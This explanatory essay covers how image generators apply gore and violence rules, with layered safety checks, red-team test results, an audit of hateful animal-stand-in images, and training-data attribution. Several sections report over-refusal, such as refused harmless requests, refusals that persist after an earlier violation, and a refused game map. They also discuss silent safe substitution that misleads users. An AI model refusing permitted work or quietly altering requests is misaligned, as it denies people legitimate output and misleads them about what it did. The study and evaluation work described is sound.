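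OpenAI's rule does not address whether the diagram is correct. A drawing that puts the liver on the wrong side can comply with every restriction on gore, yet it could do more harm in a medical course than an accurate picture with too much blood.

A horror film poster is also artistic, but posters usually hang where people can't avoid seeing them. The exception depends on the context of the request, and it is unclear whether that includes where the picture will appear. OpenAI's separate rules for the Sora feed handled this well, because a creator could still make a picture unsuitable for a general audience. The developer has no comparable second check on a printed poster.

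The request also doesn't mention blood. A dark house with one lit window would satisfy it, as would a masked man with a bloody knife. The artistic exception permits gore but doesn't recommend it. A rule about the most extreme pictures therefore doesn't settle how graphic the poster should be by default.

A **road accident** is usually not violence in the ordinary sense, because nobody means to hurt anyone. A picture of one may show severe injuries, or only two damaged cars and some broken glass. The user might want it for a driving lesson, a news illustration or a false insurance claim. The first two purposes could qualify for an exception, but the third would break OpenAI's ban on fraud even if the picture showed no people.

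If the user names a real victim, the rule about likeness may apply. OpenAI forbids using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about whether the picture is authentic, but doesn't explain who can consent for someone who has died. A request for an invented victim in a recognizable real accident is even harder to judge, because the picture wouldn't use anyone's likeness but the real victims' families could find it just as painful.

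A request for "something disturbing" specifies a reaction but not a subject. An empty playground at night, a doll with human teeth or a mutilated body might all fit. OpenAI's rule allows the first two but excludes the most extreme images of mutilated bodies unless the context is suitable. A model can therefore satisfy the request without drawing gore, but the rule doesn't specify how disturbing the picture should be.

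### When the request gives no context

An exception for context is hard to apply to a two-word request. An image generator could apply the exception only when the user gives context, so "something disturbing" would get an unsettling picture without extreme gore. It could also infer the context from the request itself, since "surgical diagram" suggests medicine and "horror film poster" suggests art.

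These approaches are compatible. The model can use any evidence of purpose in the request and apply the ordinary restriction if there is none, but it shouldn't invent a purpose. For example, a rewriter could turn "a road accident" into "a graphic news photograph of a road accident", adding both the gore and a justification for it. The word "news" would not be evidence of why the user wanted the picture, because the rewriter added it.

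The structure of the Model Spec supports this cautious reading. OpenAI allows context to override its lowest-ranking rules, which it calls guidelines. If a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, the model may swear without explicit permission. The rule on erotica and gore ranks higher, so context can't override it and only helps to show that a request falls within one of the exceptions in the rule.

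A stated purpose may not be enough either. In discussing material that users provide, OpenAI says that its restrictions on sensitive content have no "good cause" exception, and that a model shouldn't supply new forbidden material even for seemingly legitimate research. This is hard to reconcile with an exception for scientific contexts. One way to do so is to require that the picture itself suit the scientific use. A medical illustration might qualify, but mentioning a study wouldn't make an arbitrary picture of a mutilated body acceptable.

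### Graphic pictures nobody requested

OpenAI and Google both write about what their models should not "generate", so their rules can cover a picture that the user never asked for. ChatGPT would have broken the 2025 rule if it had produced extreme gore in response to a request to restore a missing photo. The check on finished pictures that OpenAI describes for ChatGPT Images 2.5 can also catch a forbidden picture that came from an innocent request.

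Rules about what users may do work poorly when a request is missing its picture. A person who forgot to attach a wedding photo hasn't used the service for violence, deceit or any other prohibited purpose, even if the resulting picture is unacceptable.

OpenAI makes an exception that lets a model transform sensitive material the user supplied, for instance by translating or summarizing it, because the user already has the material and the transformation adds little risk. The user must include the material directly. A title or a link isn't enough, so mentioning a missing photo shouldn't be enough either. Without the photo, the model has nothing to transform, and any gore in the result is new.

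OpenAI tells the model not to "create or infer missing parts" of forbidden content that a user provides. Suppose someone uploads a torn photograph of a wounded soldier, and the tear runs through the wound. Adjusting the contrast would only transform the existing picture, but repairing the tear would require the model to invent part of the injury. The exception for transformations probably wouldn't allow the repair, though the historical exception might.

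These rules don't cover many strange pictures. The naked man with a fish's head that Digital Trends described isn't necessarily erotic, and a fish's head doesn't imply blood or injury. OpenAI's 2025 rule doesn't mention nudity or surreal bodies, so the picture could be allowed under it and still be a bad response to someone who wanted an old photo repaired.

The more relevant rules cover misunderstood requests. The Model Spec separates harmful instructions from the risks of pursuing the wrong objective and making mistakes while carrying out a task. Generating a picture based on a missing photo falls under the latter two, because the user's instruction was harmless. In August 2026, OpenAI also clarified how its models should handle "false or unsupported premises". The mistaken belief that a photo is attached is such a premise, whatever the model would have drawn.

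## Refusing, blocking and drawing something milder

A developer's rules affect a picture only if some part of the system applies them. If a user asks for a battle scene with more gore than the rules allow, the system can refuse before it draws anything, withhold the finished picture (an output block) or draw a milder battle instead (a safe substitution).

### What the user sees

Refusals and output blocks look much the same to the user. A chat assistant gives a written reply instead of a picture, and a service for developers returns an error. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes asking GPT Image 2 for six pictures and getting none. The error began "Your request was rejected by the safety system", but the developer couldn't tell whether the request or the finished pictures had caused it. The developer also reports that the service sometimes returns fewer pictures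 than requested and gives no reason.

Some services explain even less. Most of the image services in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) had a specific error code for filtered content, but Google's Nano Banana returned only "unknown". The researchers worked out what "unknown" meant by sending Nano Banana prompts that other services had blocked. An ordinary user can't easily make that comparison, so they don't know whether to change the request or retry the same one.

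After a safe substitution, the user still gets a picture, possibly with no sign that the request was changed. *A Safety Report* calls this "implicit sanitization" in Google's Nano Banana Pro, which alters prompts to make the pictures milder. ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 relies on blocking instead, and when its filters miss a request, it tends to draw the disturbing picture in full. On one safety test, 52 percent of Nano Banana Pro's results were safe, compared with 40 percent of Seedream's.

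### The layers of checks in ChatGPT Images 2.5

OpenAI published its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 on September 8, 2026. It describes checks at three points:

1. **The request.** Before the request reaches the image generator, language models compare it with OpenAI's policies and refuse it if it breaks them.
2. **Everything the generator receives.** A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, examines the text and any input pictures. It can handle both, so it can also judge them in combination. A portrait of a neighbor is harmless, and so is an instruction to add bruises to a face, but the two together may not be.
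3. **The finished picture.** The same safety model examines the result before the user sees it, and blocks it if it breaks the rules.

The second step, which OpenAI calls "input blocking", counts as a refusal here because no picture exists yet. An output block can happen only at the third step.

OpenAI released a successor on November 4, with *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), and has published a separate system card for it.

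### Why checking the words is not enough

Checking a prompt's words gives the same result for every picture the prompt could produce, even though some may be much more graphic than others.

Suppose the request "a road accident" produces a forbidden picture one time in fifty, and 1,000 people make it. A word check can either refuse them all, which prevents 20 forbidden pictures and 980 acceptable ones, or accept them all, which lets the 20 through. A picture check that catches 90% of forbidden pictures and wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable ones would stop 18 of the 20 and lose about 10 of the 980. Improving the word check could not match this, because all 1,000 requests use the same words.

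A request to restore a missing photo is even harder for a word check to catch, because it contains nothing violent. If the user uploads a blank file, the check on input pictures finds only a white rectangle, so any gore must come from the chat model or the generator. OpenAI's second check reads the text sent to the generator, so it could catch an injury that the chat model describes in the revised prompt. If the generator adds the injury, only the check on the finished picture can catch it.

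A prompt's wording can also be a poor guide to its subject. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) tested a harmless subject, using models trained to refuse requests for pictures of feet. The models refused most prompts that contained the word "feet", but all except one always drew a picture when the prompt used a rare expression for feet.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) shows how much each layer contributed in the previous system. OpenAI generated 3,112 pictures from requests designed to break its rules, and an automated grader judged that 685 of them broke the rules.

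| Check | Forbidden pictures caught, out of 685 |
|---|---|
| Words | 529 (77.2%) |
| Finished picture | 598 (87.3%) |
| Either | 658 (96.1%) |

The picture check caught 129 pictures that the word check missed, and the word check caught 60 that the picture check missed. Both missed 27, compared with about 20 if their mistakes were independent, so their mistakes overlap only a little and each check adds protection. But these requests were meant to produce forbidden pictures, and their wording often showed it. The word check would presumably catch a smaller share of the forbidden pictures that come from innocent requests.

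The picture check compares the picture with the rules rather than with what the user wanted, so it won't stop a strange but permitted picture.

A system can also check the finished picture before deciding whether to draw a milder one. In *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), a model looks at both the prompt and the resulting picture, and rewrites the prompt if the picture is unsafe, trying to keep as much of the original idea as possible. The instructions used to build its training examples count weapons and "disturbing imagery" as unsafe, so the model would probably rewrite many battle scenes that OpenAI's rules allow.

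### How often forbidden pictures get through

For Images 2.5, OpenAI again wrote requests intended to produce forbidden pictures and ran them through the whole system. For each request, the user would see a safe picture, no picture, or a forbidden one. The table gives the results for Sunburst, one of the two versions of the model.

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown | Shown by Images 2.0 |
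|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
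| Other, such as religious figures | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |

"Blocked" covers both refusals and output blocks, so the table doesn't show which layer stopped a request.

OpenAI doesn't explain the contrast between violence and sex. One likely reason is that violent requests have more acceptable answers. A picture of a battle can show less blood and still answer the request, and OpenAI's rules forbid only extreme gore. A request for explicit sex has few milder versions that would still answer it, so the system usually shows nothing. The violent requests may also have been closer to what the rules allow, in which case more of them would have produced acceptable pictures without any softening. The figures therefore don't show that OpenAI is more permissive about violence.

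The violence filter may nevertheless miss forbidden pictures more often than the sexual-content filter. The percentages fit a test set of 467 violent requests and 193 sexual ones. Of the violent requests, 79 did not end in a safe picture, and 3 of those showed the user a forbidden one. Of the sexual requests, 173 did not end in a safe picture, and 1 of those showed a forbidden one. With so few failures, the difference could easily be due to chance.

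The apparent improvement on violence could be chance too. Images 2.0 showed 9 forbidden pictures for the same 467 requests, and Sunburst showed 3. OpenAI compared the systems with an exact McNemar test, which leaves out every request on which both systems succeeded or both failed. The test calculates how likely coin tosses would be to split the remaining requests at least as unevenly.

Whether the difference is statistically significant depends on how many requests both systems failed. If all 3 of Sunburst's failures were also among the older system's 9, the systems would differ on 6 requests, all in Sunburst's favor. The probability of a split that one-sided in either direction by chance is 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3 percent, which is below the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. OpenAI reports that no difference in forbidden pictures shown met that threshold, so the older system must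 have handled at least one of Sunburst's 3 failures correctly. The probability is therefore between 7 percent (for a split of 7 to 1) and 15 percent (for 9 to 3).

This result doesn't mean that the systems are equally safe, because the test was too small to settle the question for such rare events. With twice as many requests and the same failure rates, the split would have been at worst 18 to 6, and the probability about 2 percent. For sexual content, where the count fell from 4 to 1, even complete overlap would give a probability of 25 percent. The other version of the model, Flare, showed as many forbidden violent pictures as Images 2.0.

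OpenAI did find significant changes in the other two columns. Across all requests, Sunburst returned safe pictures more often and blocked fewer requests than Images 2.0.

These percentages don't apply to ordinary use, since most people aren't trying to get forbidden pictures. They also depend on how OpenAI set up the test. In April, OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0 implied that about 0.9 percent of its test requests led to an undetected forbidden picture, but in September the figure for the same system was 1.64 percent. The grader, the requests or the tested configuration must have changed, so figures from different system cards can't be compared directly.

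### A test with a very different result

In *AnimalFarm*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (November 2026) audited hateful pictures in which animals or toys stand in for human groups. Propagandists have long used this device, as when the Nazis drew Jewish people as rats. GPT Image 2, the developer counterpart of ChatGPT Images 2.0, returned a hateful picture for 66.6 percent of the written requests. OpenAI's figure for forbidden hateful pictures from Images 2.0 was 0.36 percent.

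Both figures can be correct, because the tests differ in almost every respect.

Chu and colleagues collected 792 pictures from an internet forum and kept the 35 that two reviewers independently judged clearly hateful. They described each scene in words, then varied the character and the language and ran every version three times. GPT Image 2 therefore received 1,050 requests based on only 35 scenes, and if its safeguards failed to recognize one scene, that could produce up to 30 failures. OpenAI's set was meant to cover its policies broadly, and requests of this kind may have made up a small share of it or none.

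People labeled the pictures in the audit, while OpenAI used an automated grader. The people had first read the version of each scene with human subjects, so they knew what the cats and rabbits stood for. When Chu and colleagues gave 4,370 of the hateful pictures to GPT-5.5, it identified only 73.9 percent of them. If OpenAI's grader had a similar weakness, it would have counted some hateful pictures as safe. Images 2.0 returned pictures graded safe for 82.7 percent of the hate requests. If one in ten of those pictures contained a message that the grader missed, the true failure rate would be more than 8 percent.

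Chu and colleagues used a definition of hate from Anthropic, while OpenAI applied its own policy. The audit's labelers agreed on 96 percent of the pictures, but nearly all the pictures were hateful, so they would often have agreed by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.56, a moderate score on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The labelers disagreed mainly about ambiguous signs such as colors and clothing. Someone who saw only the picture might find no hate in it, but Chu and colleagues did not test this.

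The audit used OpenAI's service for developers. OpenAI says its own evaluation covered the whole safety system, which may have included checks that the developer service lacks or applies more loosely.

In the audit, every picture that GPT Image 2 returned for a written request was hateful, and how often it returned one depended on the language of the request. The language shouldn't much affect a check on the finished picture, so checks on the words probably did most of the blocking. Chu and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and they caution that a missing picture isn't always a refusal.

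OpenAI's low figure for hate therefore can't be assumed to cover every kind of hateful picture. Its figure for gore is probably less affected by this problem, because a grader can recognize an open wound without knowing the history of a stereotype.

### Over-refusal

A system that blocked every request would never show a forbidden picture, so it would get a perfect score in the last columns of OpenAI's table. To measure over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking requests that the rules permit, a test also has to include permitted requests. OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5 reports no such test. Over-refusal matters at OpenAI's scale because people now create 4 billion pictures a week with its tools. If the safeguards wrongly stopped one in a thousand, they would stop about 4 million a week.

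*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the first large test of over-refusal for image generators. A language model wrote 4,600 requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a tutorial on blowing up buildings in the video game Minecraft. It then turned some of them into 1,785 harmful requests. Cheng and colleagues tested five systems on the harmful requests and a sample of 1,800 harmless ones. They counted a harmful request as handled safely if the system refused it or produced a harmless picture.

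| System | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless violence requests refused | Harmful violence requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% | 34.0% | 77.0% |
| DALL-E 3 for developers | 18.5% | 67.4% | 15.0% | 64.0% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% | 32.5% | 69.0% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% | 86.5% | 97.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% | 1.5% | 18.5% |

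Systems that handled harmful requests more safely generally refused more harmless ones. The two versions of DALL-E 3 make this trade-off easy to calculate, because Cheng and colleagues suspect both used the same filters, with stricter settings in ChatGPT. Suppose 1,000 requests sound dangerous and 100 of them are harmful.

- The developer version refuses about 167 harmless requests and produces about 33 harmful pictures.
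- The ChatGPT version refuses about 465 harmless requests and produces about 18 harmful pictures.

The stricter settings prevent about 15 harmful pictures and 299 harmless ones, or roughly 20 harmless pictures for each harmful one. If half of the 1,000 requests were harmful, that ratio would be only about two to one. The right setting therefore depends on how many users mean harm and on how bad the harmful pictures are. Losing 20 game illustrations may be reasonable to prevent one sexual picture of a real person, but harder to justify to prevent one picture with a little too much blood.

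A generator can sometimes avoid this trade-off. DALL-E 3 for developers refused fewer harmless requests than Imagen 3 and also handled more of the harmful ones safely. A better filter can improve both numbers, while a stricter setting on the same filter improves one and worsens the other. Some refusals didn't improve safety. In the category of illegal activities, ChatGPT refused 74 percent of the harmless requests and only 67 percent of the harmful ones, perhaps because the harmless versions used more alarming words.

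These rates are far higher than an ordinary user would see, because Cheng and colleagues kept only requests that another model tended to refuse. The systems they tested are also old. Newer evidence is more scattered, but it shows that over-refusal persists. It includes the sensitive but harmless prompts for which Nano Banana 2 returned no picture. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for interactive stories, also reports that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital.

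Earlier messages in a conversation can also cause over-refusal. In *The Violation State* (2026), researchers asked a chat assistant for four harmless pictures in each of 30 conversations where an earlier request had broken the content rules. The assistant refused 116 of the 120 requests, including all 30 for a picture of a coffee cup. It drew all 40 pictures when the researchers used the same words in fresh conversations, so the refusals must have come from the conversation history. Requests to write a short computer program succeeded in both settings.

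Even a blank picture can make a model more cautious. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this with 1,319 harmless written requests that models often refuse, sending them with and without a picture.

| Model | Harmless requests refused: no picture | Blank picture | Ordinary photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5% | 15.6% | 15.5% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 5.8% | 23.0% | 24.3% |
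| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 40.0% | 74.1% | 77.6% |

A blank picture had about the same effect as a photo, so the models were not reacting to the picture's content. They also refused more of the harmful requests. These models answer in text, and nobody has shown that image generators behave the same way. But a chat model that decides whether to call an image tool could have the same tendency. If so, a user who uploads a blank file by mistake might get a warning about content rules instead of being told that the file is empty.

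### Whether a silent substitution is honest

Safe substitution seems to offer a way around the trade-off, because the user gets a picture and the developer avoids a forbidden one. OpenAI trained the thinking mode of Images 2.0, which reasons before it draws, to turn forbidden requests into safe ones. In OpenAI's test, 6.7 percent of the thinking mode's pictures broke the rules before filtering, compared with 22.0 percent in the ordinary mode. The filters then caught 87.5 percent of the forbidden pictures from the thinking mode and 96.1 percent of those from the ordinary mode, perhaps because the thinking mode had already avoided the most obvious cases. After filtering, the two modes were almost equally safe.

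The user of the thinking mode gets more pictures and fewer error messages. Whether drawing something milder is honest depends on what the assistant tells the user. OpenAI describes the training but doesn't say whether the assistant mentions the change.

An image generator that draws something milder than the user requested arguably doesn't need to say so. Every picture contains choices that the user didn't make, and a system that picks the breed of a dog doesn't have to announce it. The user can also see the change. Someone who asks for a horror poster covered in blood and gets a dark house with one lit window will notice that the blood is missing.

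But safe substitution overrides something the user specified, whereas picking a breed fills a gap in the request. A user who isn't told will probably assume that the system tried to draw what they asked for and failed. They may keep rewording the request, or pay for more attempts, when no wording would work. By not telling them, the system leaves them with a false belief about why the picture looks as it does, even though the picture itself is not a lie.

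The problem is worse when the user can't tell that the picture has been softened. Suppose a first-aid trainer asks for an illustration of a deep burn and the system draws a milder one. The trainer may have asked because they don't know what a deep burn looks like, and the trainees would then learn to recognize the wrong injury. A refusal would have been less convenient but less harmful. A softened picture of a massacre would similarly mislead students if a teacher used it to show how people died.

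Telling users that an image has been made milder can help people with bad intentions find the limits of the rules, but a refusal reveals about as much, and the explanation can be general. A message such as "I left out the visible injuries" gives the trainer enough information without describing how the filter works or accusing an innocent user of asking for something forbidden.

A chat assistant can easily add such a sentence, since it already writes a reply to go with the picture. Adding one is harder for a service that returns only a picture. A developer can compare the original prompt with the revised one, if the service provides it, but the comparison won't reveal a change that the generator makes because of its training.

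Current tests give developers little reason to deal with this. In OpenAI's table, any harmless picture counts as safe, so a picture of a teapot would count as a success even if the user had asked for a massacre. A needlessly mild answer to a permitted request wouldn't count as over-refusal, because the user received a picture. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers text models, has a section on avoiding deceptive interactions with users, but neither the Images 2.0 nor the Images 2.5 system card reports a comparable test.

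Cheng and colleagues measured part of the problem by having a language model rewrite harmless requests to make refusals less likely, then checking by hand whether the meaning had survived. For requests that sounded illegal, rewriting cut ChatGPT's refusal rate from 74 percent to 3 percent, but only 44 percent of the rewritten requests still meant the same thing. A user who sees only the finished picture would have no direct way of knowing whether the rewrite had changed the meaning of their request.

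## Whether a disturbing picture comes from the training data or from design

Checking the finished picture can keep a disturbing image from the user, but it doesn't explain why the generator made one. One common explanation is that the model learned from disturbing pictures. Another is that the developer built a system that tends to produce them. These explanations overlap because developers also choose the training data.

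### Attributing a picture to a cause

A picture is due to a factor to the extent that changing only that factor would change what the system draws. Generators sample at random, so the comparison has to be between rates and not between single pictures:

effect of a factor = rate of disturbing pictures with it − rate without it, with everything else unchanged.

| Factor | A change that would test it |
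|---|---|
| Training pictures | Train the same model again without the graphic ones |
| Training objective | Use the same pictures, but also train the model to decline requests it can't interpret |
| Later tuning | Use the model as it was before tuning |
| Prompt rewriting | Send the generator the user's exact words |
| Checks | Turn them off and look at every picture |
| The request | Change one word, such as "restore" |

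People outside the company can usually change only the request, so what they believe about the other factors is mostly guesswork.

The effects of training data and design don't have to add up to 100 percent. Suppose "a road accident" produces a gory picture in 2 percent of attempts, but only because the training data included gory photos and the rewriter sometimes adds the word "graphic". Removing either the photos or the word would bring the rate to zero. Each factor accounts for the whole 2 percent, so it makes no sense to ask which was the real cause.

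For training pictures, the strictest version of the test is to remove one picture, retrain the model and measure how much the output changes. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that doing this for every picture would take far too much computing power. Researchers therefore estimate which pictures mattered, and sometimes check the estimate by removing a group of pictures and retraining.

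Searching the training data for similar pictures is much easier, but it can give the wrong answer. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) warns that the training pictures that look most like a result aren't necessarily the ones that influenced it. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) gives an example from a small model that draws cars and horses. The researchers removed the training pictures that a standard similarity program matched to a generated car, retrained the model, and still got a car from the same starting noise. When they instead removed the pictures their own method picked, they got something between a car and a horse.

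### Three meanings of "designed"

Someone who says that a company designed its system to produce disturbing pictures could mean any of three things:

- **Intended.** The developer wanted this result, as OpenAI wanted DALL-E 3 to draw a wider range of people.
- **Foreseen.** The developer didn't want the result but knew that it would sometimes happen.
- **Tolerated.** The developer knew about the result, could have done more to prevent it, and left things as they were.

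Claims that a developer intended, foresaw or tolerated disturbing pictures each need different evidence. The prompt rewriter's instructions or the goals of the tuning could show intent, and tests from before the release could show that the developer foresaw the problem. Evidence that the developer tolerated it has to come from what it did after people reported the problem.

OpenAI foresaw one such problem in 2023. Early versions of DALL-E 3 sometimes produced sexualized pictures in response to harmless requests, including one for a person enjoying a picnic in the park. OpenAI added a classifier to detect such pictures. When it found one, the system ran the request again and steered the sampling away from whatever had triggered the classifier. On a set of prompts chosen to provoke the problem, the rate of sexualized pictures fell to 0.7 percent. OpenAI released the model knowing that a few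 would remain.

A developer can also intend a feature without intending all its results. Lens always outputs a prompt because its developers wanted every request to end in a picture, but they didn't choose the bad picture that may result when a request makes no sense. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI or Google intended disturbing replies to harmless requests, and it is hard to see what either company would gain from them.

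### "It drew this, so this was in its data"

When a generator draws something horrible, people often conclude that its developer trained it on horrible pictures. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. The model drew a mutilated body.
2. A model can draw only what its training pictures showed.
3. So the training data contained pictures of mutilated bodies.
4. Those pictures are the reason that the model drew one in response to this request.

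The third step follows from the first two, but the second is false as stated, because a picture can come from training data that contains no picture of that kind. Zhang and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, but no red triangles. They then tested whether their method could trace a red triangle back to its sources in the training data. The training picture it ranked highest was a triangle 91 percent of the time for shape, and red 91 percent of the time for color.

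A model could produce a man with a fish's head in the same way, from ordinary portraits and photos of a fish market. It might also put together an open wound from skin, raw meat and red paint, but the result would probably be less convincing than if its training pictures had included wounds. It is therefore reasonable to assume only that the training pictures must have shown the ingredients. This supports a much weaker conclusion, since almost any large collection includes pictures of butcher's shops.

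The argument is stronger when the model has memorized a picture. In 2022, OpenAI looked for copies by giving a model 50,000 captions from its training data and comparing each result with the original picture. A few hundred were true duplicates. Almost all of these were simple graphics, and every one had many near-duplicates in the training data, such as the same clock showing different times. OpenAI then removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the data, and the retrained model reproduced none of the originals. Copying therefore mostly affects pictures that appear many times in the training data, and the only way to establish it is to find the original.

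The fourth step can fail even if the third is true. A model may have been trained on thousands of pictures of wounds and still draw one only because a word such as "restore" suggested damage. According to the imputation account, a model fills in the sort of picture that usually comes with such a request. The wording and the data then act together, because the wording determines which part of the data matters.

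### Training the same model on different data

The best evidence comes from *No Safe Dose*, in which Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained a text-to-image model from scratch several times, varying the training pictures but keeping the same architecture, settings and number of steps. They started with 7.94 million captioned pictures, of which a safety classifier had flagged 1.2 percent as unsafe. They removed the flagged pictures for one version and duplicated them for others.

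Each finished model then drew 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from ordinary prompts and 9,000 from prompts meant to produce unsafe content. The same classifier judged the results. These are the figures for the four models trained on about 8 million pictures:

| Share of training pictures flagged as unsafe | Unsafe results, ordinary prompts | Unsafe results, prompts meant to provoke them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
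| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

The training pictures have some effect, but the request has a much larger one. With any of these collections, changing the kind of prompt raised the rate of unsafe pictures at least fifteenfold. For ordinary prompts, the unsafe training pictures made no measurable difference, and Friedrich and colleagues attributed the remaining rate of roughly 1 percent to classifier errors.

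This doesn't completely rule out an effect on ordinary requests. With only 1,000 such prompts per model, a rise from 1.0 to 1.3 percent could easily go unnoticed, but it would affect millions of pictures a week on a service as large as OpenAI's. Testing ordinary prompts is also no substitute for testing requests to restore a missing photo, which nobody has done in this way.

The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. When the researchers put the same 96,000 flagged pictures into a collection of 1 million instead of 7.94 million, the rate of unsafe results across both kinds of prompt rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent.

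Given these figures, a single picture is also weak evidence about the training data. Suppose you think a developer is equally likely to have removed all the flagged pictures or left in the usual 1.2 percent, and you then see one unsafe picture from a prompt meant to provoke it. The cleaned model produces such a picture 18.3 percent of the time and the other model 22.8 percent, so the probability that the developer left the flagged pictures in rises from 50 percent to only about 55 percent. An unsafe picture from an ordinary prompt would give you no reason to think the developer left them in, since the cleaned model produced slightly more of those.

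The evidence would be stronger for some subjects than for others. Sexual content and nudity rose most consistently with the share of unsafe training pictures, while hate and self-harm had no clear relationship to it. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model has to be trained on pictures of nudity or wounds to draw them well, whereas a humiliating scene depends on how ordinary elements are combined. Weapons made up 37.5 percent of the flagged pictures in the original collection but accounted for only a fifth of the increase over the cleaned one.

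### Why a cleaned model still draws unsafe pictures

Across all the prompts, the model trained on the original collection produced unsafe pictures 20.6 percent of the time, compared with 16.6 percent for the model trained without the flagged pictures. By the test above, the flagged pictures account for about a fifth of the unsafe results. Friedrich and colleagues tried several other changes to find where the rest came from.

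| Version | Unsafe results, all prompts |
|---|---|
| Original collection | 20.6% |
| Flagged pictures removed | 16.6% |
| Pictures flagged by any of four classifiers removed | 13.6% |
| Original collection, safer text encoder | 13.0% |
| Flagged pictures removed, safer text encoder | 9.6% |
| Flagged pictures removed, then tuned on attractive, safe pictures | 25.3% |
| Real photos only, flagged pictures removed | 23.1% |

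The text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, had a larger effect than the flagged pictures. The safer encoder came from a separate project that had retrained it to suppress unsafe associations. Later tuning also had a larger effect than the flagged pictures, but it made the output less safe. The tuning set held about 3,000 pictures chosen for their looks, and the four classifiers labeled all of them safe. The researchers suspect that tuning made the model more capable and its pictures more realistic, and so made it better at drawing whatever the prompt described.

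They attribute much of the remainder to recombination, and argue that too few unsafe pictures got past the filter to explain it. Only 1.0 percent of the admitted pictures were rated unsafe by at least two of three other classifiers. Even a share that small can matter, because in the main experiment a share of 1.2 percent raised the rate by 4 points. But the strictest filter lowered the rate only to 13.6 percent, so missed pictures probably explain a few points at most.

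Most of the experiment used training pictures made by other image generators. When the researchers switched to 1.5 million real photos and removed the flagged ones, the model produced unsafe pictures at a higher rate than with the original, unfiltered collection. The real-photo collection was also smaller, but shrinking the collection of generated pictures didn't raise the rate. Training data can apparently make a model more likely to draw unsafe pictures even if none of the pictures in it are unsafe.

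"Unsafe" is also a broad label here. The classifier's categories include weapons, drugs and disasters, so a flooded street might count. The other three classifiers ranked the models in much the same order, but the rates they gave differed by a factor of about two. The table is therefore better evidence of what raises or lowers the rate than of how many pictures would upset anyone.

### What the training collections contain

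Audits can show what a collection contains. The best-known audits examined the LAION collections of pictures and captions from the public web, which supplied the training data for Stable Diffusion. When LAION released its first large collection in 2021, it also offered a search tool. According to *Multimodal datasets* (2021), people soon came across violent and pornographic pictures, even with searches that seemed harmless. A search tool only returns pictures that already exist, so these results show that the collection contained such pictures.

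*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) examined captions instead of pictures. The researchers took samples from two collections, one with 400 million entries and one with 2 billion, and ran them through a program that detects hateful, targeted or aggressive language. The program flagged captions at a rate nearly 12 percent higher in the larger collection, though hateful captions made up less than 1 percent of either. Filters that checked only the pictures let some of these captions through. The paper also cites a finding that nearly 30 percent of the larger collection was duplicates, which models are more likely to memorize.

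A researcher named Thiel identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) notes that the collection was taken down in December 2023 as a result.

These audits prove that developers have trained models on terrible material, but they don't show that any particular generated picture came from it. They also cover only public collections. OpenAI and Google have not opened their training collections to outsiders, so the audits provide little evidence about the pictures that ChatGPT and Gemini invented in 2026.

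OpenAI's 2022 account is more informative about cause because the company tested the effect of filtering the training data. It built classifiers for graphic violence and sexual content, starting with a few hundred examples of each and adding pictures that people had labeled. It set them to catch nearly all such pictures, even though this meant flagging many harmless ones. It then trained two versions of an earlier model, GLIDE, one on the full collection and one on the filtered one. When asked for explicit or graphic pictures, the filtered version generally produced less of that content. OpenAI also warned that an unfiltered model might return such pictures for innocent requests, but it published no figures for either claim.

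The filters removed about 5 percent of the collection, and most of those pictures broke no rule. Filtering also raised the share of men the model drew for "a ceo" from most to almost all. In the captions, the word "woman" became 14 percent less frequent, while "man" became only 6 percent less frequent.

OpenAI corrected for this by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight. Suppose a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. To set the weights for real pictures, OpenAI trained a program to estimate the probability that a picture came from the unfiltered collection. A picture with a probability of 0.8 got a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1 percent of their original values.

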